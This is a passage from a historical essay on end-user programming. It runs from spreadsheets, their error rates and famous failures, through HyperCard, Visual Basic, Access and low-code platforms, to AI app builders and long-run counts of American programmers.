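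In *The spreadsheet interface* (1990), Bonnie Nardi and James Miller of Hewlett-Packard Laboratories argued that a beginner has to grasp only that a cell stands for a quantity and that a formula relates quantities to each other. To add up eight numbers in an ordinary programming language, a programmer writes a loop and names a counter and a running total, while a spreadsheet user writes SUM(C1:C8). Most of the eleven users they interviewed needed fewer than ten such functions. One of them, an accountant they called Jennifer, had used spreadsheets for five years without learning how to repeat an operation over a range of cells. She held a responsible job and built complicated models, though in most languages that gap would have kept her from writing anything useful.

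The weakness of the spreadsheet's design is that it shows the data but hides the program, whereas COBOL let a manager read the steps but not see the data they worked on. When something went wrong, many of the people Nardi and Miller interviewed traced the links between cells with pencil and paper.

### Why accountants took to it

Hopper had concluded in the 1950s that business departments had no shared notation comparable to mathematics, so she offered them English. But accountants did have one in the layout of the columnar pad, with its numbered rows and columns, on which they drew up budgets and accounts. VisiCalc's designers copied it directly. Accountants using VisiCalc, much like physicists using FORTRAN, therefore already knew how to write the problem down.

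Spreadsheets also suited people who did not yet know exactly what they wanted. Jeremy, another participant in Nardi and Miller's study, had to prepare business plans for joint ventures with foreign companies. Programmers were available, but he found it easier to build the models himself than to keep explaining his needs to a programmer, because he was discovering the variables as he went. He would think he had finished, look at the grid and see that he had forgotten something. Brooks had written that clients usually do not know what questions they must answer. Jeremy didn't know either, but with a spreadsheet he could find out in an afternoon without taking up anyone else's time.

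A third reason was that people got useful results quickly. Nardi and Miller thought the greatest advantage of spreadsheets was motivation, because people had a working model of their own problem after a few hours. A request to the data processing department took much longer. Nardi (1993), in *A Small Matter of Programming*, cited a survey that put the average corporate backlog in 1990 at 29 months.

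Accountants mostly used spreadsheets for different work, so the comparison with COBOL is not quite fair. Payroll and billing systems, which had to run every week for years and serve the whole company, generally stayed with professional programmers. Spreadsheets were used for budgets, forecasts and loan comparisons, which had been done on paper or belonged to the "invisible" backlog of jobs that nobody had bothered to request.

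### The expert was seldom alone

Nardi and Miller (1990) reported in *An ethnographic study of distributed problem solving in spreadsheet development* that building spreadsheets together "is the rule, not the exception". They had started with the usual assumption that a spreadsheet was a tool for one person, and planned to interview users one at a time. But husbands, wives and colleagues kept joining in, because the spreadsheets were partly theirs.

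They sorted people into non-programmers, programmers and a middle group they called local developers. Local developers were domain experts who liked computers, read the manuals and helped everyone else. Jennifer said one in her finance department stayed late at night to play with spreadsheets.

In one small company, the chief financial officer, Betty, built the spreadsheets for customers, sales and accounts. She chose the layout and wrote the basic formulas. Her husband Buzz, a professional programmer, added charts and the more complicated formulas, and taught her new features when she needed them. Ray managed a finance department in a large corporation. He had taken an advanced course in writing macros (small programs that automate a spreadsheet) but preferred to spend his time on forecasts. He asked a programmer in customer support to write the menus his staff used to enter data.

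Hamming had pictured the expert preparing the program in place of the programmer. Betty and Ray did most of the work themselves but could call on a programmer, and they were now the ones in charge. A COBOL programmer wrote the whole system from the accountant's description, whereas Buzz added his pieces to a spreadsheet Betty had already built. He could see what she wanted by looking at the spreadsheet, so she did not have to write a specification.

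The study was small, and the researchers recruited participants through acquaintances. Four of the people they described were programmers or married to one, which must have made help easier to find than it is in most offices. Miller later recalled grumbling to Nardi that a finding came from "only one subject!" But other researchers found the same pattern. Wendy Mackay at MIT found "translators" who adapted programmers' customisation files for their colleagues, and a group at Xerox's laboratory in Cambridge found "tinkerers" who did much the same in an office.

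Gantt and Nardi (1992), in *Gardeners and Gurus*, interviewed 24 people, mainly engineers and architects, at seven companies that used computer-aided design software. Professional programmers were rarely involved, because the local developers were skilled enough to write the programs. Three of the companies had made local developer an official role, with time and resources for the work, and one called these people "gardeners" because they were supposed to grow productivity. Making the role official was a partial answer to the problem at Apex, where the analysts who wrote everyone's APL programs had no recognised job and worried about their careers.

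Ralph Kimball, a consultant whom Nardi interviewed about a different office system, estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of the people in any department were inclined to take up programming. They wrote about half of the more advanced applications, and professional support staff wrote the rest. At least 80 per cent of users never went beyond the simplest kind of program. If other offices were similar, a department of accountants could meet its own programming needs only if it included one or two accountants who were nearly programmers.

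### How many people program this way

The best-known count of end-user programmers comes from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who predicted in 1995 that the United States would have 55 million "performers" of end-user programming by 2005. In *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers*, Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005) found that his method relied on undocumented judgments. A longer version of their work, *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*, explains that the figure actually estimated how many people would use computers in businesses, whether or not they programmed, and that it assumed the share of workers who used computers would stay constant.

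Scaffidi and his colleagues replaced the judgments with official survey data on what people did with computers at work. They allowed for rising use and combined the result with the government's projections of employment. Their forecast for American workplaces in 2012 was:

| Group | Forecast for 2012 |
| --- | --- |
| People who use a computer at work | 90 million |
| People who use spreadsheets or databases | over 55 million |
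| People who describe themselves as programming | over 13 million |
| Professional programmers | under 3 million |

The second figure happens to match Boehm's, but the paper calls these 55 million people potential end-user programmers, because using a spreadsheet can mean anything from building a model of a company to typing names into a list. People who repeat the number often drop the word "potential".

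The number of programmers in the survey behind the forecast depends on what respondents took "programming" to mean. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Type of computer activity at work by occupation and industry, October 2003* reports that 77 million Americans used a computer at work. Of these, 64.2 per cent (about 49 million) used spreadsheets or databases, and 16.4 per cent (12.6 million) did "programming". Even in service occupations, which include cooks, cleaners and security guards, 11.9 per cent of computer users reported programming. Many of them were probably setting up a device or a schedule rather than writing code. An accountant who writes formulas all day, however, may not think of this as programming and would then have answered no.

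*End-User Software Engineering and Why It Matters* gives a range of 12 to 50 million end-user programmers, against about 3 million professionals. The two groups would have been equal in 2012 if about one in eighteen of the 55 million spreadsheet and database users had built something that ran again on new data. Applying Kimball's 10 to 20 per cent to these users would give 5.5 to 11 million, although he was talking about another product. End-user programmers therefore outnumber professionals even on a fairly strict definition of a program, unless nearly all users only fill in other people's spreadsheets.

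### Spreadsheets that organisations relied on

Many spreadsheets mattered to people other than those who made them. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) collects surveys of their importance. One examined all 402 non-trivial spreadsheets in a single organisation and found that 46 per cent were important or very important to it, and that 59 per cent were used at least monthly. Another asked 256 people to describe one of their spreadsheets and name the most senior person who used its data, and 42 per cent named the chief executive. Respondents may have chosen a spreadsheet they were proud of, so the second survey is weak evidence about typical ones.

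Researchers found 9,120 spreadsheets with formulas in the files that investigators seized from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. These spreadsheets contained more than 20 million formula cells.

One spreadsheet error became famous because important decisions rested on the result. *Growth in a Time of Debt*, published in 2010 by the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that rich countries with public debts above 90 per cent of national income had on average shrunk by 0.1 per cent a year. Politicians in Europe and America cited it in arguments for cutting public spending. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a course and could not. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet, and he found a formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 although the countries continued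 to row 49, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

Herndon and his teachers, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, calculated that average growth should have been 2.2 per cent. The wrong range accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of it came from years that Reinhart and Rogoff had left out and from the way they weighted countries, which gave a single bad year in New Zealand as much influence as 19 years in Britain. They admitted the spreadsheet error and defended their other choices. A professional tester would probably have caught the wrong range, but objecting to the weighting required knowledge of economics.

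The other case is JPMorgan's loss of about $6.2 billion in 2012, in the unit of a trader nicknamed the "London Whale". Early that year the unit adopted a new model of value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a few days in a hundred. The bank's own investigation, published in 2013, found that the model ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets and that staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when its author had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet calculated the change as 10/210, or 4.8 per cent, instead of 10/105, or 9.5 per cent. This made markets look about half as volatile as they were.

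The formula made the positions look safer while they were growing, though it did not cause the trades, and managers ignored other warnings. The man who built the model was an expert in financial mathematics, but he had never built one of this kind and got less support than he asked for. The bank's reviewers approved the model even though they had noticed that the manual process was prone to error.

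### Error rates

Famous failures don't show how common spreadsheet errors are, because spreadsheets that work rarely get written about. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii spent many years collecting better evidence. His main measure was the cell error rate, the percentage of cells in which somebody made a mistake, not counting cells that are wrong only because they use another wrong cell.

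Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, set these rates beside those of professional programmers, taken from the inspections in which colleagues read new code line by line before anyone tests it:

| Who made the errors | Sample | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional programmers, in new code | Four collections, about 10,000 inspections in all | 1.9 to 3.7 per 100 lines |
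| People building spreadsheets alone in experiments | 14 studies, 967 people | 3.9 per 100 cells |
| Authors of three spreadsheets in real use | Close inspection of every cell | 1.2, 2.2 and 2.5 per 100 cells |

These error rates are close enough to suggest that domain experts do not write much less accurately than professional programmers. The comparison is rough, because a line of code is not the same as a cell and many of the people in the experiments were students. Inspections also miss some errors, so the real rates for programmers and for spreadsheets in use must be higher than the reported ones.

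Professional programmers and spreadsheet authors differ in how they test their work after writing it. In an earlier review, Panko reported that about a third of all software development effort went into formal testing, which left errors in only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of lines. Spreadsheet authors rarely test systematically. Most only check whether the results seem reasonable, a method Panko considered ineffective.

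Small error rates add up quickly, as they did with the payroll program's 40 defaults. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) applies the same calculation to the distinct formulas in a spreadsheet. If each of 100 formulas has a 3.9 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 98 per cent (1 − 0.961^100). If testing cut the error rate to 0.2 per cent, that chance would be 18 per cent.

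Panko's 2016 paper combined six studies, mostly by commercial auditors, that found errors in 94 per cent of 85 spreadsheets in real use. Writers on spreadsheets often quote this figure, but the audits date from 1995 to 2001, and the firms probably saw spreadsheets that somebody already considered important or suspicious. The firms also defined errors differently. One counted a spreadsheet only if its results were off by at least 5 per cent, while others counted any mistake. An older British audit of 273 spreadsheets submitted with tax returns recorded only errors that meant more tax was due, and found them in 11 per cent.

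Serious errors are much rarer. Panko asked the heads of two auditing practices how often they found what one called a "show stopper", and according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), both said about 5 per cent. This figure is based on two people's impressions, but no better one seems to exist. A manager might reasonably accept a 5 per cent risk for a sales forecast, but not for a company's published accounts.

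Few spreadsheet authors realize how likely they are to make errors. In an experiment that Panko ran with a colleague in 1999, people who had just finished a spreadsheet gave a median estimate of 10 per cent for the chance that they had made an error, but 86 per cent had made one. When Panko told the class this and asked who thought they were among the 14 per cent without errors, well over half raised their hands.

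Panko found no significant difference in error rates among undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet practice, and business students with at least 250 hours of it. The experienced group made about half as many errors per cell, but it had only 17 members, too few to settle whether experience reduces errors.

In one of his experiments, 86 per cent of the people who built a spreadsheet alone made an error, against 27 per cent of the groups of three. In an earlier experiment, pairs did no better than individuals, and groups of four did only slightly better. The joint work that Nardi and Miller saw may therefore have prevented some errors. But Buzz's role was to add features to Betty's spreadsheets, and nobody was responsible for checking her work for mistakes.

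### Testing tools for people who do not test

In the late 1990s, a group of computer scientists began to treat this as an engineering problem. Their field became known as end-user software engineering, which Ko and colleagues distinguish from related research by its focus on quality. It aimed to help people who program for their own purposes test, debug and reuse their work without first becoming professionals. The main research group, the EUSES Consortium, organised a workshop whose papers, the *weuseII proceedings*, argued that professional methods usually do not suit such people. The group wanted software that would work with users to improve the quality of their programs.

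Its best-known tool was called "What You See Is What You Test". In a research spreadsheet, every cell with a formula began with a red border. When a value looked right, the user ticked it, and the border moved towards blue, along with the borders of the cells that had fed into it. Suppose the payroll paid time and a half after 40 hours:

`=IF(B2>40, 40*C2+(B2-40)*1.5*C2, B2*C2)`

If the user ticked the pay of someone who had worked 38.5 hours, the cell's border would turn only purple, not blue, because that case did not test the overtime part of the formula. It would turn blue once the user had also checked someone who had worked 46 hours. The tool in effect showed an accountant which cases to check, and knowing that is a large part of a professional tester's skill. In experiments, people who used the tool tested more thoroughly and were less overconfident.

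The main commercial spreadsheets did not adopt it. Excel gained simpler aids, such as arrows that show which cells a formula uses and a small green triangle on a formula that differs from its neighbours. These would help someone already looking for a mistake. Panko wrote in 2016 that spreadsheet software still had no built-in way to run a set of test cases. Companies could buy separate checking programs, but in one study he cited, these caught only 27 per cent of the errors the researcher had planted.

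Overconfidence is probably the main reason people test their spreadsheets so little. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of an error will not spend hours on testing, however pleasant the tool. Panko thought that people who build spreadsheets should spend 20 to 40 per cent of their time on testing, as software companies do. When researchers suggested this to them, the usual reaction was that it would be crazy. They were right about a budget that one person uses once, but the same person, with the same habits, may later build a spreadsheet that the chief executive relies on.

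Language models could change this, because they can check a spreadsheet with little effort from its author. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) gave 20 models a simple spreadsheet for a computer chip factory with 12 planted errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, eleven of the models found at least nine, and the weakest found four. People working alone have found about 60 per cent of the errors in similar experiments, a smaller share than the better models found. The models were less reliable at finding omissions, such as a profit formula that left out fixed costs, which people also tend to miss.

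Real business files are harder for models. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested them on whole tasks in financial modelling, charting, and debugging errors such as double counting and mismatched units. The three best models completed between 24 and 35 per cent of the tasks. They were good at making charts and laying out new spreadsheets, but much weaker at finding out why an existing one was wrong. Both tests are older than the strongest models now available, and neither measured whether people who use such models end up with fewer errors.

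### What spreadsheets left to professionals

The evidence for the dependence claim is mixed. Domain experts decided what the important spreadsheets should do and wrote most of them, and companies used the results to set budgets, value assets and judge risk. No earlier tool had given domain experts so large a part in business software. But organisations generally kept payroll, billing and customer accounts in systems that professionals built and maintained. The experts' spreadsheets also often had no tester, so companies depended on software that would not have passed the checks they required of their own programmers.

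Spreadsheets do not support the employment claim. In 1990, after a decade of spreadsheets, the backlog was 29 months, so they had hardly satisfied the demand for programs. The number of professional programmers in the United States also kept growing. Someone had to write the spreadsheet software, the databases that supplied its data, and the macros that Ray did not want to write.

Nardi was more interested in repeating the spreadsheet's success in other fields than in replacing programmers. She thought spreadsheets worked because they offered a small set of operations that matched the user's job, in a visual layout the user already understood. General programming languages, in her view, would not do the same for people with no interest in computers, however easy the languages were to use. She wanted nurses, librarians and teachers to have tools that suited their work as well as the grid suited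 accounting, and she complained that the software industry had hardly begun to make them.

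## From HyperCard to low-code tools, 1987 to 2026

Few software companies made the specialised tools that Nardi wanted. Most sold general-purpose kits for drawing a program's screens instead of coding them. In most languages of the 1980s, creating a window with two boxes and a button took a lot of code. With a visual tool, the user dragged the boxes and button into place and wrote a few lines of code to run when somebody clicked the button. Many of these tools also had built-in database connections, so a box could show and change a stored record with hardly any code.

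### HyperCard

Apple released HyperCard in August 1987. Its author, Bill Atkinson, gave it to Apple on the understanding that it would come free with every Mac, according to History of Information's *Apple Introduces Bill Atkinson's HyperCard, Referencing Vannevar Bush and the Memex*. O'Reilly's *'A programming tool for the rest of us'* quotes him as wanting to "bridge the gap between the priesthood of programmers and the Macintosh mouse clickers". Backus had used the word "priesthood" for the programmers who opposed FORTRAN.

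A HyperCard program was a "stack" of cards, each of them a screen with text fields, pictures and buttons. In a payroll stack, every worker could have a card with fields for hours, rate and gross pay, and a button with this script in HyperTalk, HyperCard's English-like language:

```
on mouseUp
  put field "Hours" * field "Rate" into field "Gross"
end mouseUp
```

This is as easy to read as COBOL, and nobody has to describe the digits first. But the calculation runs only when somebody clicks the button. If a clerk corrects the hours and forgets to click, the card shows the old pay beside the new hours. A spreadsheet would have recalculated the pay. Anyone who builds a program this way has to think of every event that should trigger a calculation.

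About a million copies of HyperCard went out in its first year, according to IATH, a humanities computing institute at the University of Virginia, but probably few recipients built much with it. Oren (2004) guessed in *A Eulogy for HyperCard* that most buyers used it as a quick address book, if at all. David Weinberger recalled in *HyperCard@25*, on Joho the Blog, that when he heard Atkinson present the program, building stacks seemed beyond typical users, although he soon built one for his own company.

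Oren also thought HyperCard's great success was how easy it was to start using. It came with many examples whose code anyone could change, and many of the people who changed it were teachers and artists with no training in programming. Mishra (2025), in *The Stranger Who Changed My Life*, remembers it as a tool for people who work out what they want by tinkering and would never have written a specification first.

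Some stacks became important to people other than their makers. *Alas, HyperCard!* (1998) reports that the newsletter TidBITS ran its subscriptions, databases and website production on HyperCard, and that other users controlled laboratory equipment with it. The article also gives a first-hand account of regular paid work on HyperCard projects for businesses, schools and home users. HyperCard therefore produced its own specialists, as APL had at Apex.

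Apple never settled what HyperCard was for. In 1990 it handed the product to its subsidiary Claris and began charging for the new version. HyperCard never got the rewrite it needed to handle colour properly. By late 1998 Apple had moved the whole team to QuickTime, its video software, and an executive reportedly told staff that development would stop. Apple withdrew HyperCard in 2004 without moving it to Mac OS X, so people who wanted to go on using their stacks had to keep old Macs or start again.

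Atkinson blamed himself for a different mistake. In a 2002 interview excerpted by MacSurfer, he said he "missed the mark" because he had grown up in a "box-centric culture" and never thought of linking stacks on different computers. The Web did this a few years later and took over much of what people had used HyperCard for. But a TidBITS writer still had plenty of HyperCard work in 1998, so Apple seems to have given up on HyperCard while people were still using it.

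### Visual Basic and Access

Visual Basic also began as a tool for people who were not programmers. In late 1987 the software developer Alan Cooper joined a sales call to Bank of America, where a manager wanted a version of Windows that would suit everyone from systems administrators to tellers. According to Lucas's *Something Pretty Right*, a history published by the low-code company Retool, Cooper decided to let each user build their own version by dragging buttons and lists onto a form and drawing arrows to connect them.

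Microsoft bought the software, and Bill Gates had a team combine Cooper's forms with the BASIC language. The team dropped the arrows because it thought a diagram would not work for larger programs, so users had to write BASIC for each event. The IT History Society records that Cooper had meant his versions more for end users and that Microsoft's work made the product a tool for programmers.

Programmers needed Visual Basic because writing a Windows program in C was so hard that the standard textbook ran to more than 1,000 pages. When Visual Basic came out in 1991, personal computers were threatening the jobs of people who wrote COBOL for mainframes, and Cooper remembered some of them telling him that he had saved their careers. According to Lucas, two thirds of business programming on Windows PCs was in Visual Basic by 1998, and the language had nearly 3.5 million developers at its peak,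 though that number probably includes many people who programmed only occasionally.

Other companies sold ready-made parts for Visual Basic, such as calendars, charts and barcode readers. HyperCard had add-ons too, so this explains only some of the difference. Microsoft probably had a stronger motive to keep improving its product, since it needed businesses to write software for Windows. It released six main versions of Visual Basic in seven years, while HyperCard users waited for colour. Professionals were no safer from the vendor's decisions, though. In 2002 Microsoft replaced Visual Basic with VB.NET, a similar language, but according to DevClass, it gave users no way to migrate their old programs.

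Microsoft Access (1992) came out of a database project that also supplied Visual Basic's code editor. It kept tables, forms, reports and queries together and was easier for office workers to use by themselves. To get the sales report from the SQL example, a manager dragged REGION and AMOUNT into a grid, chose "Sum" for the amount and typed >100000 underneath. Access wrote the SQL, including the HAVING line. To include only individual sales over $100,000, the manager had to add AMOUNT to the grid again and choose "Where". Managers no longer had to learn SQL's keywords, but they still had to know that filtering regional totals was different from filtering individual sales.

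Departments could run small Access databases for years. Problems usually began when many people used one file over a network, which could slow or corrupt it. Professionals typically fixed this by moving the tables to a database server and keeping the Access forms as the interface.

### A leave-approval app

In the 2010s, companies such as Mendix, OutSystems, Salesforce and Microsoft sold similar kits that ran on the Web, which the market research firm Forrester called "low-code". The user described the data as tables and the links between them, then set out what should happen at each stage in a diagram of boxes and arrows, much like the one Microsoft had dropped from Visual Basic. The vendor hosted the finished app, so the user could publish it with one click.

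Suppose an office manager wants to replace a company's paper form for holiday requests:

1. The manager creates two tables. One lists employees, their managers and the days of leave they have left, and the other lists requests.
2. The tool generates a request form from the second table, and the manager rearranges it.
3. In the diagram, the manager adds a check that refuses any request for more days than the employee has left.
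4. The next box emails the employee's manager, with buttons to approve or decline.
5. After approval, the app subtracts the days and tells the employee.
6. The manager publishes the app, and employees sign in with their company accounts.

Someone who has never programmed could probably build a holiday form in a few days. *Low-Code Programming Models*, a research review in *Communications of the ACM*, finds low-code most suitable when a program would save time, but not enough to justify paying a professional. It also recommends low-code for tasks that follow rules and have few exceptions. A holiday form seems to fit these criteria well, although holiday rules have some exceptions too.

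In December, an employee with 4 days of leave left asks for 3 days before New Year and 5 after it. The check compares all 8 days with the 4 left and rejects the request, although the last 5 belong to next year's allowance. The office manager can add a rule to split the request, but will then need others for part-time staff, unpaid leave and offices with different public holidays, and with enough rules the diagram becomes as hard to follow as code.

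The payroll system also needs a record of who was away. Low-code products come with connections to popular software, but an old COBOL payroll system may accept only an overnight file in a fixed layout. Somebody has to write the program that produces that file and decide what to do if the transfer fails halfway. If the app resends the whole file, payroll may deduct the same days twice.

Mistakes in access rights are harder to notice. The manager might add a box for the reason for an absence, which could contain medical details, and hide it from everybody outside the personnel department. In some tools, this only removes the box from the screen, and anyone who knows where to look can still open the table that holds the data.

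The app also has a mistake that a quick trial would miss. Suppose an employee with 5 days left requests 3 days and then another 4 on the same morning. Both requests pass the check because the app subtracts days only after approval. If the manager approves both, the employee ends up with minus 2 days. An experienced tester would try this case. One fix is to reserve the days when a request arrives and return them if the manager declines.

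Fixing a live app carries its own risk, because visual programs often don't work well with the tools programmers use to compare the old and new text of a program and keep both. The ACM review lists this among the drawbacks of visual languages, and O'Reilly's *Low-Code and the Democratization of Programming* makes the same complaint about LabVIEW, a visual language used in laboratories. The company may also be unable to move the app to another vendor's platform. Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, defined low-code platforms in 2019 as improving productivity "at the expense of portability across vendors".

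### Gartner's forecasts

Gartner also made the best-known forecasts about low-code. Ramel (2019) reported the first one below in *Application Development Research Predicts Low-Code Tooling Takeover*. Gartner announced the second in June 2021 (Gartner, 2021), the third that November (Gartner, 2021), and the last in 2022 (Gartner, 2022).

| Published | Forecast | For |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2019 | Low-code makes up more than 65 per cent of application development activity | 2024 |
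| June 2021 | People who are not technology professionals build 80 per cent of technology products and services | 2024 |
| November 2021 | 70 per cent of organisations' new applications use low-code or no-code tools, up from under 25 per cent in 2020 | 2025 |
| December 2022 | People outside IT departments make up at least 80 per cent of the users of low-code tools, up from 60 per cent in 2021 | 2026 |

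The four forecasts measure different things: activity, products, applications and users. Forrester went further, predicting that 75 per cent of companies' software development would use low-code by the end of 2021. *Low code by the numbers* (Rabinowitz, 2021) quotes Tom Davenport, a professor of IT and management, who called such forecasts "a fool's errand" because people define low-code differently.

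Gartner's estimates of the low-code market depend heavily on which software it counts. In February 2021 it put that year's market at $13.8 billion, but in December 2022 it put the same year's at $18.5 billion. The later figure included $4.7 billion for software that links applications to each other. Without that software the total is again $13.8 billion, so the increase probably came from adding the category.

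Even if a forecast of low-code's share of new applications came true, low-code might account for a much smaller share of the work. Suppose a company builds 100 applications in a year, 70 with low-code tools at two weeks of work each and 30 without them at 50 weeks each. Low-code then accounts for 70 per cent of the new applications but only 140 of the 1,640 weeks of work, or about 9 per cent.

There seems to be no public count that would settle any of the four. The nearest measurements are of spending, which understates the use of cheap tools. Rabinowitz compared the $13.8 billion with the $517 billion that businesses spent on software that year, which puts low-code at less than 3 per cent of that spending. In Gartner's projection for 2023, products aimed at employees outside IT accounted for under $1 billion out of $26.9 billion. Most of the projected spending was on broader platforms and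 automation software, which professionals also use.

The best measurement of actual applications covers a different market, free Android apps. In 2018 the security researcher Marten Oltrogge and colleagues examined 2.3 million of them and found that at least 11 per cent had been made with online app generators.

Gartner sells advice to companies that are choosing technology, and vendors use its reports in their marketing. The low-code vendor Jitterbit, for example, offers readers a Gartner report titled *Why AI Won't Replace the Need for Low-Code Application Platforms*. Gartner therefore has little to gain from forecasting that the market for a new kind of product will stay small, though this does not make its forecasts wrong.

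### Citizen developers

Employees who build apps outside the IT department are known as citizen developers. The ACM review describes them as amateurs who chose another career and tend to know more than professional programmers about the work the program is for. It also describes a middle group, "semi-developers", who resemble the local developers that Nardi and Miller met. According to the review, citizen developers would usually need some training before they could use visual languages.

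Gartner reported in 2021 that 41 per cent of employees outside IT built or customised technology. That is at least twice Kimball's estimate of the share of office workers inclined to program, so it probably includes many people who only adjusted a report or a dashboard. VentureBeat's *The low code tipping point is here* (2021) reported another Gartner survey from that year, in which half of the people who did such work produced something for users outside their own department. By Ko and colleagues' definition, those people were doing more than end-user programming.

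Domain experts who use low-code tools seldom work entirely alone. In an article published by ServiceNow, which sells such tools, Rabinowitz reported that only 6 per cent of low-code development happened without any involvement from IT. "Involvement" could mean anything from approving an account to writing the difficult half of the app, but the low figure is believable because a vendor has reason to present its tools as easy to use. In December 2026, *Бизнес осваивает разработку без программирования* (roughly, "Business takes up development without programming"), an article in the Russian newspaper Ведомости, reported that low-code sped up the building of company apps but still did not remove the need for IT specialists.

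Help from IT matters because citizen developers cannot see much of what they publish. Oltrogge and colleagues found that 7 of the 13 app generators they analysed relied on standard code that attackers could reconfigure. People who used those generators had no practical way of knowing this, and one flaw could affect thousands of apps.

There is little evidence about what happens when a citizen developer leaves, but it is clear how their workflows can break. Workflows often sign in to other systems with their author's account, so they can stop when the company closes that account. This is common enough that Microsoft calls such workflows "orphaned" and gives administrators a way to find them and assign new owners. A new owner can restart the leave app but may not know why it treats the Leeds office differently, and Naur thought documents could not preserve that kind of understanding. At best,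 IT departments inherit these apps, and at worst, nobody notices them until they fail, as could have happened with the undocumented bonus model at Apex.

### AI app builders and low-code products

Since about 2023, people have been able to describe an app to a language model instead of drawing diagrams. Accepting the resulting code without reading it became known as vibe coding. Dynamic Business' *The complete guide to low-code and no-code AI app builders in 2026* says a founder who cannot code can now have a working app with a database, sign-in and hosting in under an hour. The office manager could therefore replace all six steps with a paragraph of English. Walsh (2025), in *From no-code to know-nothing*, thought this might kill the no-code movement before it had properly begun. He regretted that because drawing workflows had at least taught people something about how programs work.

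Low-code companies face growing pressure from AI-native tools, according to Gartner's *Appian Turns to Modernization as AI-Native Tools Threaten the Low-Code Market* (2026), and vendors are adding AI features to defend their share. But Appian, a low-code company that sells mainly to large organisations, has kept growing. Its revenue rose 18 per cent in 2025, to $726.9 million, and StockStory's *Appian (NASDAQ:APPN) Delivers Impressive Q2 CY2026, Full-Year Outlook Exceeds Expectations* (2026) reports a rise of 19 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Appian then raised its revenue forecast for the year to $849 million, from at most $817 million in February.

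Appian's chief executive, Matt Calkins, argued to investors that February that customers bought safety and support and that code was the cheap part. About 80 per cent of the company's revenue came from government and heavily regulated industries, and he said no buyer had ever suggested vibe-coding a critical system. Low-code has not removed the specialist at this end of the market. In the same accounts, professional services, meaning work by Appian's own staff for its customers, brought in $40.6 million, a fifth of the last quarter's revenue and 36 per cent more than a year earlier.

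In independent reporting from the accounting profession, Gaetano (2026) also finds little impact on the market so far, though apps written with AI are changing how accounting firms deal with their software suppliers (*Vendors aren't losing sleep over vibe-coding — yet*). Vendors' warnings deserve more suspicion. Appian, which sells an alternative to apps built with AI in isolation, warns in *Global Survey Uncovers an "Aloneware" Crisis* (2026) that such apps threaten companies' stability and raise maintenance costs.

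Low-code platforms and AI coding tools are also merging. Appian has announced that customers will be able to use coding agents such as Claude Code to build and update apps on its platform. Forrester's *The AppGen And Low-Code Platforms Landscape, Q2 2026, Is Out!* (2026) treats low-code and AI app generation as one market, and Gartner's newer definition of low-code, reproduced in Openbase's *Enterprise Low-Code Application Platforms*, includes generative AI. Anyone checking the forecast of 70 per cent for 2025 will have to decide whether an app that a model wrote from a written description counts as low-code.

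Appian's growth is also weak evidence about simple apps. Calkins expected companies to adopt AI-generated code for low-value uses where mistakes matter little, and most of what citizen developers build is probably of that kind. A bank may keep its loan system on a low-code platform for years but move its holiday form to an app builder.

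## Why programming jobs grew as tools improved, 1950s to 2022

Almost every tool since FORTRAN came with a promise that organisations would need fewer programmers, yet the number of Americans who wrote software for a living kept growing until at least 2022. In 1958, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the new occupation at only "several thousand" people. Paschell and Willis (1958), in *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Officeworkers*, reported that companies filled most of the posts by training employees who already knew the subject. These employees often came from accounting departments, because much of the work moving to computers was accounting. Many of the first business programmers were therefore domain experts who had changed jobs.

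Some companies also employed coding clerks, who turned the programmers' instructions into machine code. Assemblers and compilers took over this work, and the Bureau's list of computer occupations for 1970 does not include coding clerks. By then the country had well over 100,000 programmers.

### Counting programmers since 1950

Nobody has counted American programmers the same way throughout this period, so the closest thing to a long series combines two sources. The first two columns below come from *Science and technology employment, by occupation* (Science and Engineering Indicators, 2006). The last comes from *Occupations in Information Technology* (Beckhusen, 2016), a Census Bureau report that converted older figures to the 2010 categories.

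| Year | Technicians and programmers | Mathematicians and information technologists | All IT workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | 22,000 | 4,000 | not counted |
| 1960 | 181,000 | 18,000 | not counted |
| 1970 | 397,000 | 157,000 | 450,000 |
| 1980 | 507,000 | 317,000 | 781,000 |
| 1990 | 800,000 | 784,000 | 1.5 million |
| 2000 | 700,000 | 1,881,000 | 3.4 million |
| 2010 | | | 4.0 million |
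| 2014 | | | 4.6 million |

All these groups are broader than programmers. The 22,000 people in the first row must be nearly all technicians, since there were only several thousand programmers eight years later. IT workers include managers, network administrators and help-desk staff. Even so, the growth is too large to result from how the groups are defined, because IT workers rose from 0.6 per cent of the labour force in 1970 to 2.9 per cent in 2014.

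Counts of programmers alone are patchier. Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues (1974), in *Computer Manpower Outlook*, a report for the Bureau, put the number of programmers in 1970 at 176,500, alongside 102,700 systems analysts. They expected 250,000 programmers by 1980, which was slower growth than in the 1960s. They thought ready-made programs would reduce the work, and that research on simpler languages might eventually let people outside computing "by-pass programmers". *Enumerating full-time programmers* estimated that there were 180,000 in 1973 and suggested that colleges reconsider whether their many programming courses were justified as job training. By 1983 the Bureau's household survey counted about 440,000. Differences in survey methods are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

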